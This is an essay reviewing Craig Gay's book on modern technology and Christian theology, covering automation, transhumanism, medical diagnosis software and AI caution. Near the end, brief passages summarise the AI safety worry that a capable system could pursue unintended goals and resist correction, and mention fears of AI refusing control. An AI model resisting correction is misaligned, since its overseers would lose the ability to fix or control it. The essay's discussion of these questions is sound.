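His teachers and his workplace probably pushed him in the same direction. Gill finds the basic challenge of Gay's technology book in Peter Berger's remark that modern societies assume they can turn every human problem into a technical one. Berger probably supervised Gay's thesis, since Gill, a reviewer, calls him Gay's "doctor-father", or doctoral supervisor, though only in passing. Regent also hosted several of the critics Gay draws on. Regent College's *The Laing Lectures* lists Neil Postman as the speaker in 2000, Berger in 2002 and Albert Borgmann,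 a philosopher of technology, in 2011.

### From the alphabet to automatic machines

InterVarsity Press published *Modern Technology and the Human Future* in December 2018. Gay doesn't think technology itself is the problem, and he begins the book's first chapter with the phonetic alphabet, which he believes made people more fully human. Northern Semitic peoples seem to have devised it around 1500 BC to record simple business dealings. It later preserved Israel's account of a God who stood outside nature and spoke to particular people, who then had to answer him. Reading and writing also let people step back from their surroundings and examine their own thoughts. Gay concludes that the alphabet helped them become responsible individuals, capable of the mature and freely given love that Christianity asks for.

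Gay worries about modern machines because they leave people out. Gill explains that Gay distinguishes tools, which people use for their own particular purposes, from machines, which run automatically and replace human choice and action as far as possible. A carpenter with a chisel, for example, has to learn how wood behaves, while someone who types measurements into an automatic cutter does not. Gay predicts that automatic machines are "more likely to detract from our ordinary embodied experience" than to improve it. By embodied experience he means life lived through the body, among other people and physical things.

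He looks for signs of this in how people think, work and treat one another. Eddy Wu, reviewing the book for Reading Religion in 2022, lists among Gay's concerns mass unemployment, the loss of private life, and people learning to prefer speed to slow thought. Jackson Watts, reviewing it for the Helwys Society Forum, found the evidence of disruption convincing. But Gay's prediction is about the balance of harm and benefit, which a list of harms can't establish. A video call is a poor substitute for a visit, for example, but it may be the only way a grandmother can see her family abroad that week.

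### Profit and the mechanical world picture

Gay uses two terms from physics to explain why technology keeps moving in this direction. Momentum is the force that technological change has built up over the past 150 years, and inertia is its tendency to continue towards automation. Both are due in large part to money, and here Gay applies his earlier criticism of the money metric to machines. A firm that compares a clerk with a program by cost alone will often choose the program. Watts reports that Gay sees these economic interests as the main reason people haven't resisted more.

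Gay knows this pressure from his own work as a college administrator. He described it in a 2019 interview with John Bucher, *Technology and the Human Future*, in the magazine of the Council for Christian Colleges & Universities. Online degrees spare students from moving, but they also let a college hire fewer teachers and do without some of its campus. Gay told administrators that he understood the temptation and asked them not to give up meeting students face to face. He cited Borgmann's view that people become lonely when they let technology get between them.

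Gay finds what he calls the mechanical world picture underneath the profit motive. People who hold it see the world as mere "stuff" that they may use as they like. To them, a forest is tonnes of timber and a workforce is hours of labour. Gay follows the historian Lewis Mumford, who thought people came to see the world differently before they built modern machinery. Watts says Gay traces the change partly to Descartes's philosophy and partly to a Protestant sense of duty to master nature. Gay also uses Martin Heidegger's idea of "enframing", a way of seeing everything as raw material available for use.

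Gay told Regent College that this picture is a much more serious problem than the drift away from bodily life, and that people who hold it have no chance of steering technology towards more humane ends. McCann's complaint about *Cash Values*, that Gay answers an economic problem with a change of attitude, applies here too. A hospital director who comes to see her nurses as gifts from God still has to balance a budget. Gay says calculations of cost and profit "will surely continue" to drive automation, so he needs to explain how people with a better picture of the world would change those calculations.

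### The incarnation and the transhumanist hope

Gay's alternative to the mechanical world picture is the Christian story of creation, fall, redemption and the final renewal of the world, with the incarnation at its center. Christians believe that God became a human being in Jesus Christ, that Christ rose bodily from the dead and still has a body, and that God will raise them as he raised Christ. Gay concludes that God is committed to human beings with bodies, living in a physical world, and that technology should serve that kind of life.

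He therefore rejects the transhumanist idea that the next stage of human evolution is to leave the body for machinery. He told Bucher that Christians know "such a thing can't be true", because the risen Christ remains fully human. Bass reports that Gay calls the technological worldview a kind of gnosticism, after the ancient movement whose followers sought secret knowledge to escape the body and the physical world.

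In 1999 Gay defended Christian otherworldliness as a standard by which to judge this world. In the technology book he blames a "mistaken 'otherworldliness'" for the readiness of many Christians to go along with modern technology. The two positions are compatible, because a Christian can look to another world for a standard without hoping to get there by shedding the body. But Gay's emphasis changed from relationships, which were central to his earlier theology of personhood, to the bodies through which people conduct them.

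The argument gives Christians a good reason not to hope for life as software. It is less useful against the more modest transhumanist who wants to keep her body and live in good health to 150, because believing that bodies are good gives her no reason to stop. Gay has a separate argument that applies to her. Watts says that Gay thinks people learn patience and dependence on God by dealing with natural limits, and that he draws on Martin Luther for the idea that God often meets people in their suffering. Gay also accepts that loving one's neighbour often means relieving suffering. He asks Christians to use discernment, which leaves them without a clear line between curing a disease and refusing to accept a limit.

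### His test for technologies

Gay won't say whether a technology is good or bad until he knows what kind of people its users are trying to become. In an interview with Mars Hill Audio (2020), he challenged the common argument that human beings are adaptable and will get used to new machines. He asked why people should adapt to technology instead of technology being adapted to people. Their ability to adapt doesn't show that the change is good for them.

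Gay suggests that people ask whether the technology they use every day helps them become more themselves and improves their bodily relationships with others and the world, or just does more things for them and leaves them unchanged or even diminished. He expects the answers to vary with the person and the circumstances. In his view, people who find that a technology is diminishing them should stop using it.

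His favourite technology is his road bike. He cycled everywhere as a boy and a student, stopped as an adult, and took it up again about fifteen years before the Regent interview. He says no other material addition to his life has enriched it so much. He calls the bike "a kind of gallery of sophisticated technologies", so he clearly has nothing against advanced engineering. The bike passes his test because the rider still does the work, and so grows stronger, learns to handle the bike, and feels the hill and the weather. An electric motor would take away some of this for a fit rider, but it might get someone with bad knees back on the road. Gay allows for this sort of variation.

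The bike also complicates Gay's account of profit, because companies make road bikes to sell them. Gay himself says people invented the alphabet for business, so commerce has produced some of the technologies he most admires. His case against the market has to be that it favours automation on the whole, and he would need more than a few examples to show that.

### Automated diagnosis and doctors' skills

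Gay uses medical diagnosis software as his example of a technology that fails. "I'm sure they're very good," he told Bucher of these systems, but he thought it "tragic" to introduce something that would weaken ordinary doctors' ability to diagnose disease and make everyone else depend on machines.

He leaves out what the patient gains. A woman whose doctors catch her tumour early keeps the embodied life that Gay says God has affirmed, and she may not much care whether a person or a machine found it. When Regent College asked him whether a net reduction in suffering wasn't a good thing, he answered with a line from the Christian writer Andy Crouch, that technology can save lives but does little to form people in the things that make those lives worth saving. Antibiotics also save lives without forming character, and people don't refuse them for that reason.

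Others at his college are more hopeful about medicine. Twenty-two students, staff and faculty answered an informal survey for Regent College's *Thinking About AI, Part 2* (2026), and their most common specific hope was for advances in medicine and health care. One student, Silja Lehtinen, wanted AI to speed up diagnosis without sidelining the human doctor.

Gay's worry also depends on the factual claim that doctors who rely on these systems get worse at diagnosis. He gave no evidence for this in the interview, though it is plausible because people lose skills they don't practise. A trial that counts the cancers doctors find with the software's help can't test the claim, since the software may make up for any skill the doctors have lost. Researchers would have to switch the software off after some months and compare the doctors' accuracy with their own earlier results, or with that of colleagues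 who had never used it.

How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how often doctors have to work without the system or catch its mistakes. Hospitals can also choose how to use it. A radiologist who writes down her own reading before she sees the software's keeps practising, and she can learn from the cases where they disagree. One who only signs off on the software's reading will probably get worse. Gay's questions would lead to opposite answers in these two cases, even though the software could be identical. His questions seem to work better for judging how a machine is used than for judging the machine itself.

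### AI and unintended consequences

Gay discusses AI in the technology book mainly as a form of automation. Wu warned that readers who wanted a critique of particular AI systems "may be sorely disappointed", but he thought the book's broader subject made it more original than Christian works that cover only AI.

Gay was more direct in the 2019 interview. Bucher told him that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and other technology leaders had signed an agreement, which Bucher didn't name, to stop at a certain level of AI for fear that it would refuse to be enslaved and might wipe out humanity. Gay said that such caution was in keeping with Christian belief. In Genesis, God curses the ground after Adam and Eve disobey him, and Gay takes this to mean that unintended consequences will frustrate human work for the time being, even when the work is good. He argued that larger actions have larger unintended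 consequences, so it is "probably not a good idea to push AI out too far", because nobody can foresee what would follow.

This is a reason to be careful with anything big, but it doesn't help anyone decide how far is too far. A worldwide ban on AI would also have large consequences that nobody could foresee. And large unforeseen consequences can be good. Gay himself says the inventors of the alphabet could not have foreseen the human possibilities it opened up, which he regards as among the best things ever to come from a technology. To make his argument work, he would also have to claim that in the case of AI the bad consequences are likely to be worse or harder to undo, and he didn't do so in the interview.

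Gay's caution also differs from the best-known argument in AI safety. Researchers in that field worry that a capable system may learn to pursue a goal its makers didn't intend, and may then resist correction because it would interfere with that goal. This is a problem with how particular machines behave, and engineers could in principle solve it. Gay argues that people can't foresee all the results of what they do, however well they build their machines.

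Even perfectly obedient machines would trouble Gay. Bass says that Gay doesn't seem worried about a dramatic robot uprising, and quotes him as writing that the relation of master and slave dehumanizes the master nearly as much as the slave. On this view, people could keep full control of AI and still be harmed by getting used to giving orders and having everything done for them. An AI safety researcher might count a reliable and obedient diagnostic system as a success, but Gay would still want to know how it had affected the doctors.

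### The Eucharist and daily disciplines

Bass explains that Gay thinks the wish to treat technology as a problem with a solution comes from the same engineering mentality he is criticizing, so he doesn't offer a programme for fixing it. He calls on Christians to repent of wanting to define themselves and of seeing nature as raw material, and to insist that they can't achieve personal ends by purely impersonal means. He ends the book with the Eucharist, the meal of bread and wine in which Christians remember Christ's body and receive it as a gift. People have to gather in one place to share it, and nobody can automate it.

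Bass doubts that taking the Eucharist once a week or once a month will curb anyone's appetite for mastery or loosen technology's hold, and he says that Gay "admits as much about himself" in the book's personal conclusion. Bass wants daily disciplines, including Sabbath rest, solitude and life in close community.

Gay's admission strongly supports Bass's objection. Few people can have thought harder about what the Eucharist implies for technology, yet by Bass's account Gay is still a fairly typical North American consumer of it. The objection also fits Gay's own view of how machines affect people. If they do so through hours of daily use, an hour on Sunday does little to offset that. Gill raises a similar worry when he asks whether Christians can live by this other view of reality all week or will leave it behind in the sanctuary.

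In his interviews, Gay moved some way towards Bass's position. He recommended Crouch's practice of "technology fasting", or going without devices for a time, and told parents to get their children off screens and into nature and the company of other people. Fasting would also help people apply his test. He points out that people don't realize how addicted they are until they have to do without, so someone may not be able to tell whether her phone is diminishing her while she is still using it.

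### Since ChatGPT

All these remarks predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Gay has continued to teach about technology since then, and in the fall of 2025 he taught *The Christian and Modern Technology*, an in-person-only course at Regent College. The published course description doesn't mention AI. It begins with gratitude for modern technology, then turns to Postman's complaint that people have let calculation replace judgment.

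Some of Gay's colleagues have commented on AI in print. Regent's 2026 survey included five faculty members, but the article names only some participants, and Gay is not among those named. Many respondents feared that AI would weaken people's ability to think and judge, which is close to Gay's worry about doctors. Jens Zimmermann, a professor of theology at Regent, denied that AI is or ever will be intelligent, but still thought careless use of it could stunt students' minds. Gay's argument doesn't depend on whether machines can be intelligent, since they may weaken their users' abilities either way.

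Gay has also spoken publicly about AI at least once since ChatGPT appeared. On March 23, 2026, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan of the University of Notre Dame gave a Laing Lecture at Regent on the Christian voice in AI ethics. She presented a framework called DELTA, which stands for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency (Regent College, *Meghan Sullivan and the DELTA Framework*, 2026). Embodiment means respect for "the beauty and fragility of life in finite bodies", which is very close to the central theme of Gay's book. Gay gave a response to the lecture, according to St Barnabas Church's *Save to your Calendar* (2026), a notice for a screening of both on May 1. The notice doesn't summarize his response.
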